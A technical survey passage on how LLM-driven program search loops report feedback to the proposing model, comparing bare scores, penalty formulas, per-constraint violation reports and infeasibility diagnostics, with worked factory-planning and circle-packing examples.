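# Scalar Scores and Per-Constraint Diagnostics as Feedback in LLM-Driven Program Search

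## How the search loop works and what its checker can report

In LLM-driven program search, a large language model (LLM) proposes a program, an automatic checker runs and grades it, and the result goes back to the model for another attempt. The checker is ordinary code, which the person with the problem usually supplies. A search may take ten attempts or several million, depending on the system and the budget.

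FunSearch, an early system of this kind, found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code and needs thousands of samples from the language model where FunSearch used millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and found a better one for several. The method also works on engineering problems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran three open-source systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) on ten problems from computer systems research. One search, which cost $15 or less, produced a routine for spreading work across graphics processors that ran 13 times faster than the best existing one.

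A checker usually computes more than it sends back. To grade a production plan, it may test a dozen requirements and then combine the results into one score. It could send the proposer only that score, or it could list the requirements that failed and the size of each failure. Where requirements contradict one another, it could send a minimal set that cannot all be satisfied together. More detailed feedback should make repair faster because the model has less to infer, but it might also lead the model to pass the listed checks without solving the underlying problem.

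### One turn of the loop

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages that all existing systems share: keeping a store of programs, choosing a parent, generating a new program, and evaluating it. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) counts five because it lists assembling the prompt, the stage where feedback enters, separately.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran a version of the loop small enough to follow in full. In one task, the program must convert a written duration, such as "1h 30m", into seconds. The search starts from a seed, a four-line Python function that can read only the suffixes s, m and h. The checker runs the seed on 24 test cases, of which it passes about 11.

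The search then picks a parent, which in this setting is the best program so far, initially the seed. It builds a prompt from the task description, the parent's code and feedback on the parent: the score, a pass or fail for each case, and four of the failed cases with the input, the wrong output and the right answer. The proposer writes a new version. The checker runs that version on all 24 cases with a limit of 60 seconds. A program that crashes scores zero, and its error trace goes into the feedback. If the new version scores higher than its parent, it becomes the next parent; otherwise the old parent stays. The loop stops at a perfect score or after 12 evaluations, including the seed's.

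Larger systems follow the same steps in the same order, but each step is more complex. They store many programs and, to preserve variety, often divide them into separate groups ("islands") that evolve independently and occasionally exchange members. They choose parents at random, with a bias toward high scores. The proposer may edit one parent (mutation) or combine ideas from two or more (crossover). Many systems also include other programs in the prompt as inspiration; ShinkaEvolve adds six.

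### The score and the message

The checker's output has two uses, each with different requirements. Selection needs a value that ranks programs. AlphaEvolve maximises a single value, so its users must negate a cost or a delay, as Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains. The value should also be fine-grained, because if a checker returns only pass or fail, many programs tie and the search cannot tell one that is nearly correct from one that is far from correct. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a game-playing program. Many programs win the same number of matches, so the guide adds the points scored within a match, at a weight low enough that one more win always counts for more.

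AlphaEvolve can keep the best program on each of several named scores, though Google Cloud advises using no more than three to five, because beyond that almost no program is clearly worse than another. GEPA does something similar with individual test cases, so a program can survive by doing best on one of them. ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs become parents, a restriction that Cheng and colleagues note is missing from OpenEvolve.

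The proposer, on the other hand, reads text, and the message can be as long as the model's input allows. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, build this division into the interface of their system. For a program x the checker returns a pair,

f(x) = (s(x), ι(x)),

where s(x) is the score and ι(x) is "side information": compiler errors, running times, results for each test, even pictures. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), likewise, each evaluation yields one fitness value together with public metrics and written feedback, and the system stores all of it for later prompts.

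FunSearch showed its proposer only earlier solutions, according to the comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, while AlphaEvolve's prompts have room for richer feedback. But Lin and colleagues find that current systems retain mostly a program and its score from an evaluation.

The two uses are easy to mix up in an experiment. In optimize_anything, sub-scores inside the side information can also affect which programs survive, so adding them may change selection as well as the message. A fair comparison of scores and diagnostics has to isolate the effect of the message, so it must keep the selection rule fixed. Yang and Shi do this by requiring a new program, in every setting, to beat the best one so far on the same full set of tests. They vary only what the proposer sees, from no feedback to a summary in which a language model has grouped every failure.

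### Constraints, violations and solvers

Suppose a factory makes three products and must decide how much of each to produce. Its total output can be at most 100 units. It owes its customers at least 60 units of the first product and 40 of the second, and it cannot make less than 0 of the third. Every unit costs 1, and the factory wants the lowest total cost. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the three amounts, the problem is to

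- minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100, x₁ ≥ 60, x₂ ≥ 40 and x₃ ≥ 0.

Each of the four limits is a constraint, a condition that an answer must meet. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) adopts the formal definition of a constraint as the set of all combinations of values that it permits. The cost is the objective, the quantity to minimize (or, in other problems, maximize). A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Here the minimums add up to exactly 100, which is also the ceiling, so (60, 40, 0) is the only feasible plan, and it costs 100. Cheaper plans, such as (60, 30, 0) at a cost of 90, leave a customer short.

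A violation is the amount by which an answer breaks a constraint, and it is zero if the constraint holds. For a limit of the form g(x) ≤ b the violation is max(0, g(x) − b), and for g(x) ≥ b it is max(0, b − g(x)). For example, the plan (70, 20, 20) totals 110, so it violates the ceiling by 10. It also makes only 20 of the second product, which is 20 below the minimum. The other two constraints hold.

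Computers round their arithmetic, so in practice a constraint "holds" if it is satisfied to within a small tolerance. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues* gives the example of the constraint 2x = 1, which a solver tests as |2x − 1| ≤ ε, with ε typically around 0.00000001. A checker that demanded exact equality would reject answers that are accurate enough for practical use.

A solver is a program, such as Gurobi, CPLEX or SCIP, that takes an objective and a set of constraints and looks for the best feasible values, meaning the best values that satisfy all the constraints. When it stops, it reports a status. The documentation of JuMP, a language for writing optimisation models, distinguishes statuses for a proven optimal answer, a problem proven infeasible, a limit that cut the run short, and unexpected trouble such as invalid data. A proof of infeasibility means that no values satisfy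 all the constraints together. If the solver merely ran out of time before finding feasible values, they may still exist.

### Programs that give an answer and programs that state a model

For the factory problem, the proposer can write a program that outputs three numbers, or one that states the objective and constraints and passes them to a solver. *VERAS* (2026) makes a similar distinction in operations research, the field that studies such planning problems, between algorithm design and mathematical modelling with a solver. Both approaches depend on running code and on feedback from the run, but they fail in different ways, which affects what a checker can report.

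A program of the first kind produces a candidate answer, which the checker can test one constraint at a time. In a typical case, the circle-packing task of Agrawal and colleagues, the program must place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The checker returns the circles' positions and radii, the distances by which they overlap or cross the boundary, and a picture. This is a per-constraint report, which lists each failed constraint and the size of the violation. Sometimes the program is itself a search routine. In the usual setup of Georgiev and colleagues, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for the best construction it can find, and the checker still receives an object it can measure.

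A program of the second kind may leave nothing to measure. Suppose the proposer miswrites the second minimum and asks for 50 units. The minimums now add up to 110, no plan can satisfy them under a ceiling of 100, and the solver returns "infeasible". Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *ORLoopBench*, use this very conflict to illustrate their benchmark, in which a language model must repair broken optimisation models; the intended repair lowers the 50 to 40. (The cost of 1 per unit is an addition to their example.)

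In the programming forum post *Finding the reason of infeasibility in CPLEX*, ArmanZar reported that a function that lists the violation of each constraint did not work on an infeasible CPLEX model, and asked for another way to find the constraint responsible. The function had no violations to list because, as the reply explained, CPLEX does not return an infeasible point.

A more useful report for this case is an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS). *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) defines an IIS as a set of constraints and variable bounds that cannot all hold, but can once any one member is removed. In the miswritten factory model, the IIS has four members: the ceiling of 100 and the minimums of 60, 50 and 0. Ao and colleagues omit the minimum of 0 from their printed list, but it belongs in the IIS because without it the plan (60, 50, −10) would satisfy the other three members.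 An infeasible model can contain several IISs, and the tools that extract one are not generally guaranteed to find the smallest.

Existing systems respond differently to an infeasible status. In *ORThought* (2025), a language model writes code for Gurobi and repairs it after a crash or a solver error, but the loop ends if the solver finds the model infeasible. In *ORPilot* (2026), the same status goes back to the language model with a request to revise the model. Which policy is better depends on where the contradiction lies. Rewriting the model won't help if the customers' orders really do exceed the factory's capacity. The model should be rewritten if the proposer typed 50 for 40, but the status alone doesn't show where the error is. *ORPilot* proposes extracting the IIS as a next step and translating it into plain language, for instance by stating that weekly capacity conflicts with the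 minimum demand in week 3. The basic prompt in Ao and colleagues' benchmark already includes the IIS, along with the problem description, the code and the status. After each repair, the solver runs again and computes a new IIS if the model is still infeasible.

When the solver can solve a model, it returns a plan, which a checker can test like any other candidate answer. This test is needed because the solver can also solve a wrong model. If the proposer had typed 30 instead of 40 for the second minimum, the solver would have returned (60, 30, 0) with the status "optimal". Only a test of that plan against the original requirements would reveal that the second product is 10 units short.

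### Levels of feedback

The table shows the message each level of feedback would produce for two failures. The first is the plan (70, 20, 20), which a checker tests against the correct requirements. The second is the miswritten model with its minimum of 50. The plan's score is the negative of the sum of its violations, a simple penalty formula among many possible ones. The model produces no plan to grade, so its score is an arbitrary failure value.

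| Level of feedback | Message for the plan (70, 20, 20) | Message for the miswritten model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Fail" | "Infeasible" |
| Bare score | "−30" | "−1000" |
| Named failures | "Failed: total output, second minimum" | None, as there is no plan to test |
| Violation sizes | "Total output is 10 over the limit of 100; second product is 20 below the minimum of 40" | None, for the same reason |
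| Conflict set (IIS) | None, as the correct requirements do not conflict | "Cannot all hold: total ≤ 100, first ≥ 60, second ≥ 50, third ≥ 0" |

The rows can't be strictly ranked by how much information they contain, because the bare score gives a size but doesn't show which constraints failed, while the named failures show only that. The violation sizes provide both kinds of information and are enough to compute the score.

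The conflict set is on a different scale because it describes the model's requirements, not a particular plan. It also doesn't show how large the conflict is, so the four lines in the last cell would look much the same if the second minimum were 41 or 4,000. A separate calculation, called a feasibility relaxation, can measure this by finding the smallest total loosening of the constraints, under chosen weights, that makes an infeasible model solvable. With equal weights, the miswritten model needs 10 units of loosening, which could come off either of the first two minimums or be added to the ceiling.

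## What a single score tells the model and what it hides

The formula behind a bare score can change which of two plans ranks higher. Whoever writes the checker has to decide what score to give an infeasible answer and how much each violation should count against the objective.

### Three ways to score an infeasible answer

One method gives every infeasible answer the same score, usually zero, and grades only the feasible ones. *Constraint-Handling* (2010), a set of course notes, calls this the "death penalty" and rates it as probably the easiest method. For it to work, zero must be lower than every feasible score. If the factory's score is its cost with a minus sign, the correct plan scores −100 and every infeasible plan scores higher. Scoring feasible plans as 200 minus the cost avoids this.

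A penalty function subtracts something for each violation instead:

score(x) = −f(x) − w₁v₁(x) − w₂v₂(x) − …

Here f(x) is the cost, vⱼ(x) is the violation of constraint j, and the weight wⱼ is the penalty per unit of that violation.

*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998; journal version 2000) avoids having to set a weight between cost and constraint violation. A genetic algorithm breeds new candidate plans from the better ones in its population, so it only needs to know which of two plans is better. Under Deb's rules, a feasible plan always beats an infeasible one, two feasible plans are compared on cost, and two infeasible plans are compared on total violation. The same rules can be written as a single score to minimise, in which a feasible plan scores its cost and an infeasible plan scores the cost of the worst feasible plan in the population plus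 its own total violation. An infeasible plan's own cost is never used because, as Deb argues, no designer would bother to work out the cost of a design that nobody can build.

The table applies these formulas to four factory plans. The penalty columns use one weight for all constraints, and Deb's values are negated so that higher is better in every column.

| Plan | Total violation | Zero if infeasible | Penalty, weight 0.5 | Penalty, weight 2 | Deb's rules |
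|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 40, 0), the correct plan | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| (60, 50, 0) | 10 | 0 | −115 | −130 | −110 |
| (50, 40, 0) | 10 | 0 | −95 | −110 | −110 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | −50 | −200 | −200 |

### How weights and units distort the sum

At a weight of 0.5, the plan with the best score in the table produces nothing. Each unit left unmade saves 1 in cost and adds only 0.5 in penalty, so violating the minimums improves the score. (A plan with negative output would score higher still.) Any weight above 1 gives the correct plan the best score. That threshold is obvious here because every unit costs 1, but in most real problems nobody knows it beforehand. Squaring the violations, as the penalty function that Deb examined does, doesn't solve the problem. A shortfall of d then saves d in cost and adds wd² in penalty, so a shortfall of 1/(2w) improves the score at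 any weight, although at a large weight it is too small to matter.

A very large weight can help a search find feasible designs but leave it with a poor final one. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times on the design of a welded beam, a problem with four dimensions to choose and five main constraints. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations. With larger weights, every run found one, but in most cases the final design was more than 50% worse than the best known. The first feasible design found scored so far above the others that the population soon converged around it.

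Deb's rules did better, though they account for only part of the improvement. On the beam, all 50 runs came within 0.1% of the best known cost, but Deb had also changed how the algorithm encodes and combines designs and had allowed longer runs. With the old encoding, no run using the rules came within 50% of that cost. A two-variable test problem, in which only about 0.7% of the search space is feasible, gives a fairer comparison because Deb ran the same algorithm both with an older penalty method, at a weight of 1, and with the new rules. The penalty method found no feasible answer in 11 of 50 runs, while the rules found one in every run.

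The rules still add violations together, so units matter. The beam has a limit of 13,600 on one of its stresses and 0.25 on how far it may bend. Exceeding the stress limit by 1% adds 136 to the raw total, while bending twice as far as allowed adds only 0.25. Deb therefore divides each violation by its limit, so the same two violations count as 0.01 and 1. This is sensible, but it is also a choice of weights, since it assumes that exceeding a limit by 1% matters equally for every constraint.

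LLM-driven searches have the same difficulty. In one task that Cheng and colleagues studied, the program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score is 0.95 times the rate of reuse plus 0.05/(1 + running time). If time is measured in seconds, a program that cuts running time from 10 seconds to 1 can lose two percentage points of reuse and still score higher. Cheng and colleagues also report that they struggled to decide how to weigh an even load against speed in the task of spreading work across graphics processors.

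*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes an OpenEvolve search for one-to-one matchings between mathematical objects, in which a language model supplied part of the score. When that part had a low weight, pathological programs were not penalized enough, and when it had a high weight, random variation in the model's grades misled the search. The paper recommends using the language model as a filter rather than a scorer. This resembles Deb's preference for feasible answers, because a pass-or-fail filter needs no weight. A requirement that the checker omits effectively has a weight of zero. This is how a program that scheduled only one of 100 transactions got the top score on a scheduling benchmark in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026).

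### What the sum leaves out

Even with well-chosen weights, a sum doesn't show how much each constraint contributed to it. The plans (60, 50, 0) and (50, 40, 0) both have a total violation of 10 and tie under Deb's rules. The first is 10 over the ceiling, so the factory must make less of the second product. The second leaves the first customer 10 short, so the factory must make more of the first product. A proposer given only the total violation can't tell whether to raise or lower output. The penalty columns differ for the two plans only because their costs differ, and the cheaper plan is no closer to the correct one.

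Dividing each violation by its limit breaks the tie, because 10 over a ceiling of 100 counts as 0.10 and 10 below a minimum of 60 counts as 0.17. But the total still doesn't show which constraint was violated. A total of 0.25 could mean 25 units over the ceiling, 15 too few of the first product, or 10 too few of the second.

A score that counts passed checks doesn't show which ones passed. Ten pass-or-fail checks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of results, but the score takes only 11 values, from 0 to 10. A score of 5 could come from any of 252 patterns. A score of 9 could come from any of ten, so the proposer can infer that one check failed but not which one.

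A single score that ranks programs sensibly usually has to treat many different failures as equally bad. Weighting the ten checks 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 would give every pattern of passes and failures its own total, so a proposer that knew the weights could work out the result of each check. But the search also uses the score to choose parents, and with these weights it would rank a program that passes only the last check (512) above one that passes the other nine (511).

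### Learning from scores alone

A proposer can recover some of the missing information by changing one part at a time and comparing scores. Suppose the score is the negative of the total violation. The plan (60, 50, 0) scores −10. Making 10 more units of the first product lowers the score to −20, and making 10 fewer units of the second raises it to 0. One or two extra evaluations are enough here to find the right correction.

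Trying an increase and a decrease in each of n parts takes 2n evaluations, which is six for the factory and 40 for a program with 20 adjustable settings. The proposer may have to start again after each change it keeps. This is practical if an evaluation takes a second. But AlphaEvolve also accepts checkers that run for hours, according to the comparison Georgiev and colleagues reproduce.

Changing one amount at a time doesn't reveal some faults. The plan (70, 20, 20) scores −30, mostly because it makes 20 too few of the second product. Making 10 more of that product leaves the score at −30, since each unit that reduces the shortfall also adds a unit to the excess over the ceiling. Cutting the first product to 60 raises the score to −20. From (60, 20, 20), however, no change to a single amount improves the score. The factory must make less of the third product and more of the second at the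 same time, or the search must accept a step that doesn't improve the score. A per-constraint report on (60, 20, 20) would list only one violation, that the second product is 20 below its minimum.

Unlike a blind search, a language model can read the problem description, and with three amounts it could do the sums itself. Comparing scores matters more when the program is long and nobody can predict its output from the code.

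Comparing programs by score also works only if the scores differ and the differences reflect quality. *X-evolve* (2025) reports that many programs cluster around the same score late in a search, because a new program tends to score close to one of the programs the model based it on. The search can then get stuck. Scores can also vary randomly. In a network simulation that Cheng and colleagues used, small random shifts in start times changed the scores, and GEPA, which requires a new program to improve on a small sample of tests first, rejected 89–97% of proposals. Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, have a language model grade each program from −1 to 10 without fixed weights. They acknowledge that the grade may change even when the program and its output stay the same, so a small difference between two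 versions' grades may not reflect a difference in quality.

### FunSearch and what came after it

FunSearch relied on this kind of comparison. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes a prompt containing two earlier versions of a function, with the lower-scoring one labeled v0 and the higher-scoring one v1, followed by an empty v2 for the model to complete. The model thus received the scores as a ranking, and could look at what made v1 better than v0 and continue in that direction. Including two programs in the prompt worked better than including one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

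Cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, were a particularly hard case. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 points in eight dimensions.

This limited feedback was enough partly because the cap set score left out little. The model wrote only a function that gave each point a priority. Fixed code added the points in that order and skipped any that would break the rule, so the finished set was always valid and its size was the score. FunSearch also kept more detail than it showed the model. It grouped programs by their scores on each test input to preserve variety, but used the grouping only to choose which programs went into the prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the method works best with a "rich" score, such as the number of satisfied clauses in a logic problem, rather than a binary one. In 2023 they put theorem proving outside the method's scope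 because it was unclear how to grade partial progress on a proof.

Later systems added written feedback and made more use of separate metrics. *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs that rank items for users, gives the proposer the parent's code, scores and feedback. It keeps the programs with the best trade-offs among three objectives and uses a single number only to break ties. Lin and colleagues also tell the proposer which changed component affected which metric, so it doesn't have to make the comparison itself. On ten datasets, their system needed a median of 31 iterations to match the score that AdaEvolve, another search method, reached after 100.

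Searches driven by one number are still fairly common, though. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), the checker computes five metrics, but only one, a measure of agreement between two groupings, influences the search. The other four are logged. This design deliberately keeps the measure that drives the search separate from the measures that evaluate the result.

### Why failed programs should not all get zero

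Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a graded penalty instead of a zero. If every invalid program gets a zero, a nearly correct program scores the same as a plan to make nothing, so the search is likely to abandon both and lose whatever was good in the nearly correct one.

To support this, they added a mechanism to OpenEvolve that automatically retries failed programs. On the table-reordering task, one program hit the 600-second time limit. A repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. On a scheduling task, repairing a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. These two cases show that a failed program can be worth keeping. They are weaker evidence for graded scores, because the improvements came from the retries and not from the scores.

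Georgiev and colleagues give a more direct example, in which the problem is to arrange cylinders so that all of them touch one another. An obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, with minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. That score changes whenever two cylinders move closer together, while the count stays the same until they touch.

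A graded penalty again requires choosing weights, because a near miss must not outrank a valid answer. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) deals with this by having each program return two grids. The task is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. The first grid is rewarded for its number of ones, and the reward is doubled if the grid equals the best known result and quadrupled if it beats it, but a single violation makes the reward −1. The second grid, called a "prospect", gets a higher reward the fewer violations it has relative to the number expected for that many ones. A program can therefore get credit for a promising but invalid grid, while the strict rule still applies to the grid that might set a record.

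### The case for the bare score

A bare score takes little work to produce. Some results, such as a running time, are already a single number, and the person writing the checker doesn't have to write diagnostic messages. A single score also makes it easy to compare any two programs, including those from different runs or systems.

A single score takes up almost no room in the prompt. In the circle-packing task, 26 circles form 325 pairs that might overlap, and each circle can cross any of the container's four sides, so a complete per-constraint report could run to 429 entries. A prompt that shows several earlier programs would need one such report for each.

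A single score also has the advantage of not suggesting a particular fix. If a per-constraint report on the plan (70, 20, 20) shows that the second product is 20 below its minimum, the proposer may respond by making 20 more. That change alone raises the output to 130 and leaves the total violation at 30. Written advice can mislead in the same way. ShinkaEvolve periodically has a language model summarise what has worked and recommend next steps. On a task about sending data cheaply between clouds, Cheng and colleagues found that the model recommended reusing network links to save money. This advice overlooked congestion on the shared links, which slowed the transfers and lowered the scores. A measured violation is more trustworthy than a model's opinion about strategy, but it can also lead the proposer to the wrong repair. In a comparison on a different task, Cheng and colleagues got better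 results from a moderate amount of detail than from either the cost alone or the fullest report.

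## Reporting which constraints failed and by how much

Most of the work in building a per-constraint report is choosing units, a tolerance and a grouping that make the numbers useful for repair.

### Building the report

The checker first puts every constraint in the form g(x) ≤ 0, so that the same expression, max(0, g(x)), computes every violation. In the factory problem, the ceiling becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 100 ≤ 0 and the first minimum becomes 60 − x₁ ≤ 0.

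We can usually write g in more than one way, and the choice changes the size of the violation. In circle packing, two circles whose centres are a distance d apart must satisfy d ≥ r₁ + r₂. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, squares both sides of this rule. The squared form works for a pass-or-fail test, but it gives the violation in squared units, not as a distance to move a circle. For a report, g = r₁ + r₂ − d is better because it gives the depth of the overlap.

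The checker's tolerance has to be smaller than the improvements the search is looking for. If the checker ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001, a program can enlarge each of 26 circles by half that amount and add 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. Sander's best packing of 26 circles came within 0.000001 of the existing record, so a checker with that tolerance could have reported a false record. The checker Sander used has zero tolerance, shares no code with the program it tests, and adds up the radii itself. It also shrinks the packing slightly to remove rounding errors.

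Deb's method of dividing each violation by its limit puts violations on a common scale and suits stresses and production targets. For overlaps, a natural unit is the radius of the smaller circle, since an overlap of 0.005 is slight between two circles of radius 0.1 but serious between two of radius 0.01. The report should still include the unscaled violation, because that is the distance the repair has to correct.

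Finally, the checker groups the violations by type, such as overlaps and boundary crossings, and lists the circles involved by number. If it tests a program on many inputs, it reports the failing input, the wrong output and the correct output.

### Two overlapping circles

Suppose a program places circle 1 at (0.2, 0.2) with radius 0.20 and circle 2 at (0.5, 0.2) with radius 0.15. The centres are 0.30 apart and the radii add up to 0.35, so the circles overlap by 0.05. The proposer might receive this message:

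```
Invalid packing. Sum of radii: 0.350
Overlap: 1 of 1 pairs failed
  circles 1 and 2: centres 0.300 apart, radii sum to 0.350, overlap 0.050
Boundary: 0 of 8 checks failed
  circle 1 touches the left and bottom sides
```

The message suggests two repairs. Shrinking the radii by a total of 0.05 lowers their sum to 0.30, while moving circle 2 to the right by 0.05 keeps the sum at 0.35. The last line of the message, which describes constraints that hold, shows that moving circle 1 to the left would push it through the wall. A report that lists only failures omits the satisfied constraints that a repair could violate.

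With 26 circles the choice is harder. Moving circle 2 may push it into a neighbour, while shrinking it can't create a new overlap. A proposer that tries only to fix the listed violations will therefore tend to shrink circles, which will lower the score.

The proposer also has to change the code that places the circles, and the message doesn't identify the faulty line. In the circle-packing run of Agrawal and colleagues, the proposer changed algorithms in response to the diagnostics. When they showed that the radii had collapsed, it switched to linear programming, which solves problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. This method fits because r₁ + r₂ ≤ d is linear in the radii once the centres are fixed. For the two circles above, it would return radii that add up to 0.30. When the placement of the centres became the weak point, the proposer switched to a method that moves them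 using a series of linear approximations.

### One failure, a few, or all of them

A single bug can violate hundreds of constraints. Suppose a program that places 26 circles mistakenly divides every coordinate by 100 but leaves the radii, all between 0.02 and 0.2, unchanged. Every centre now lies within 0.01 of the left and bottom sides. All 325 pairs of circles overlap, and all 26 circles cross both sides, for a total of 377 violations.

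A checker that stops at the first failure would report only that circles 1 and 2 overlap, and the proposer might move those two apart. The five worst failures would be overlaps between the largest circles, which would suggest that the circles are too big. The full list has enough evidence to find the bug, but it is 377 lines long. Counts by family are shorter and more informative: 325 of 325 pairs overlap, 26 of 26 circles cross the left side, 26 of 26 cross the bottom, and none cross the right or the top. These counts show that the circles are bunched in one corner. One or two examples from each family would add the sizes.

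A report can also be too short because the program failed early. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments on code for graphics processors, the checker compiles the program, tests its output, and then times it. A program that doesn't compile has no output to test, so its report contains only compiler errors. Once the proposer fixes those, the list of failures may get longer even though the program has improved. A checker should therefore mark later checks as "not run", so that the proposer doesn't treat them as passed. It can also run each test case separately, so that the others still produce results if one crashes. Agrawal and colleagues add a step before evaluation that repairs syntax and import errors, which saves full evaluations for deeper faults.

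Yang and Shi measured how much the choice of failures matters. Their test cases either pass or fail, so there is no worst failure to pick. They compared showing the first four failures with showing four dissimilar ones, four random cases (including some that passed), or a summary in which a language model sorted all the failures into three to seven patterns. They tested each kind of feedback in two kinds of search, one that rewrote the original seed every time and one that edited the best candidate so far. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out cases over seven tasks, with ten runs per task. Two of the tasks evolve code, and five evolve prompts for a language model.

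| Message | Rewriting the seed | Editing the best version |
|---|---|---|
| First four failures | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Four dissimilar failures | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Four random cases | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Summary of all failures, without right answers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Summary of all failures, with right answers | 0.79 | 0.93 |

When the search rewrote the seed each time, showing the proposer a narrow list of failures could lower accuracy. In the task of converting durations to seconds, the first four failures included no clock times, ISO codes or number words. A proposer that saw them wrote code for the formats on the list and left out the general handling it might otherwise have included. Its accuracy was 0.56, against 0.63 for a proposer that saw neither failures nor a score.

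When the search edited its best version, this disadvantage disappeared. Solved cases drop off the list, so the "first four" change each time. On the five tasks where the proposer had to learn the rules from feedback, between 46% and 86% of the cases appeared in the list at some point in the run. The full summary with right answers was ahead by 0.17 in the second round, but the short list had caught up by the fourth. A fuller report therefore helps most when each evaluation takes so many resources that the search can run only two or three.

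The summary without right answers did worst in the second column, mainly because it left out the grading criteria for one task, writing customer-support replies. A summary that shortens the list has to keep the information that a repair needs, which in a constraint report is the limit and the size of the violation.

### Keeping programs that are best at one thing

Reporting violations separately can also help decide which programs survive. The default search in Agrawal and colleagues' system drops a program only if another one is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It then picks parents from the remaining programs, each with a probability proportional to the number of metrics on which it has the best score.

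Suppose program A scores 0.8 on each of four metrics, B scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and C scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. All three survive. B and C are each best on two metrics, so the search picks each of them half the time. It never picks A, which has the highest average. Adding the average as a fifth metric would let the search pick A, and Agrawal and colleagues did track a mean score in their circle-packing run. The surviving programs in that run used several algorithms, which gave the proposer more than one approach to build on, and some programs lasted only because their results were stable.

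If the metrics are violations, a useless program can survive too. A program that places 26 tiny, well-separated circles violates nothing, so it ties for the best score on every constraint. It drops out only when a valid packing with larger circles appears.

A simpler option is to keep the best results separately from the best program. Sander's search tested each program on 12 packing problems with different numbers of circles. It replaced the current program only when a new one had a higher total score, but it stored the best packing found for each problem, whichever program had produced it. Sander reports ten new records, but this mechanism contributed little to them because the seed program had already beaten all ten old records before the language model changed anything. The next 14 rounds raised the total score by only about 1%.

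### Linking changes in metrics to changes in code

A report on one program doesn't show whether the last edit helped or which part of it mattered. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, by Lin and colleagues, adds this information to an existing system, AdaEvolve.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that adjusts itself according to how fast the score is rising. For each island, it keeps a running measure of progress,

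Gₜ = ρGₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)δₜ²,

where δₜ is the relative improvement on the island's best score (zero if there is none) and ρ sets how quickly old improvements fade. When G falls, the island explores more. A separate rule gives more of the budget to islands that are making progress, and if all of them stall, a language model proposes new strategies.

Lin and colleagues print a sample AdaEvolve prompt in which the record of an earlier attempt shows that the score fell from 0.4569 to 0.2710 but doesn't include what the attempt changed. The prompt then includes advice against repeating approaches that didn't work.

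Component-aware feedback fills this gap with a comparison that ordinary code can make. It splits a program into named components, which are its functions and top-level constants. If p is the parent, p′ the new program, p[n] the source code of component n, and μ the list of metrics from the checker, each edit produces a record of two items:

C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p).

In each record, C is the set of components the edit added, removed or changed, and Δ is the change in every metric. Making the record requires no extra evaluation or language model call. The prompt includes the ten most recent records. When the search stalls, the system also compares programs with the original seed, which gives the model proposing new strategies the combined effect of a whole line of edits. A program may be much better than the seed even if its latest edit made it worse.

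Lin and colleagues tested the method on programs that search a collection of documents and then use a language model to sort the results. In one record, the edit cut the number of documents retrieved from 100 to 50, raised the number the model sorts at a time from 15 to 20, and removed the constant that set the step between groups. The overall score fell from 0.383 to 0.285, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 0.43 to 0.35, and the number of model calls per query fell from 18 to 1. The drop in retrieval probably came from the first change, since the other two affect only the sorting. But the record attributes all the effects to the three changes together. If two changes had affected the same metric, the proposer couldn't have separated their effects.

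The main test covered 12 datasets, with three runs of 100 iterations on each. Programs were scored by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On held-out queries, the new method averaged 0.346 and AdaEvolve 0.323, a gain of 7.2%. The new method scored higher on nine datasets and lower on three, including one where it trailed by 26%. Lin and colleagues also took programs from one dataset and ran them unchanged on four others. The new method's programs kept 90% of the score that a search on the target dataset would have reached, compared with 79% for AdaEvolve's.

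Some of the gain in quality came with greater use of tokens (the units of text a language model processes). The new programs used about 71,800 per query, a third more than AdaEvolve's. The proposer had access to the token count in every record, but the score didn't depend on it. When Lin and colleagues included tokens in the score, both methods found programs that used far fewer, and the new method was slightly ahead on quality (0.305 against 0.296) with 11% fewer tokens. A metric that appears only in the message may be useful for diagnosis, but improving it doesn't raise a program's score.

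An ablation on three of the datasets removed parts of the method to measure the effects of the extra metrics separately from those of the records of what each edit changed.

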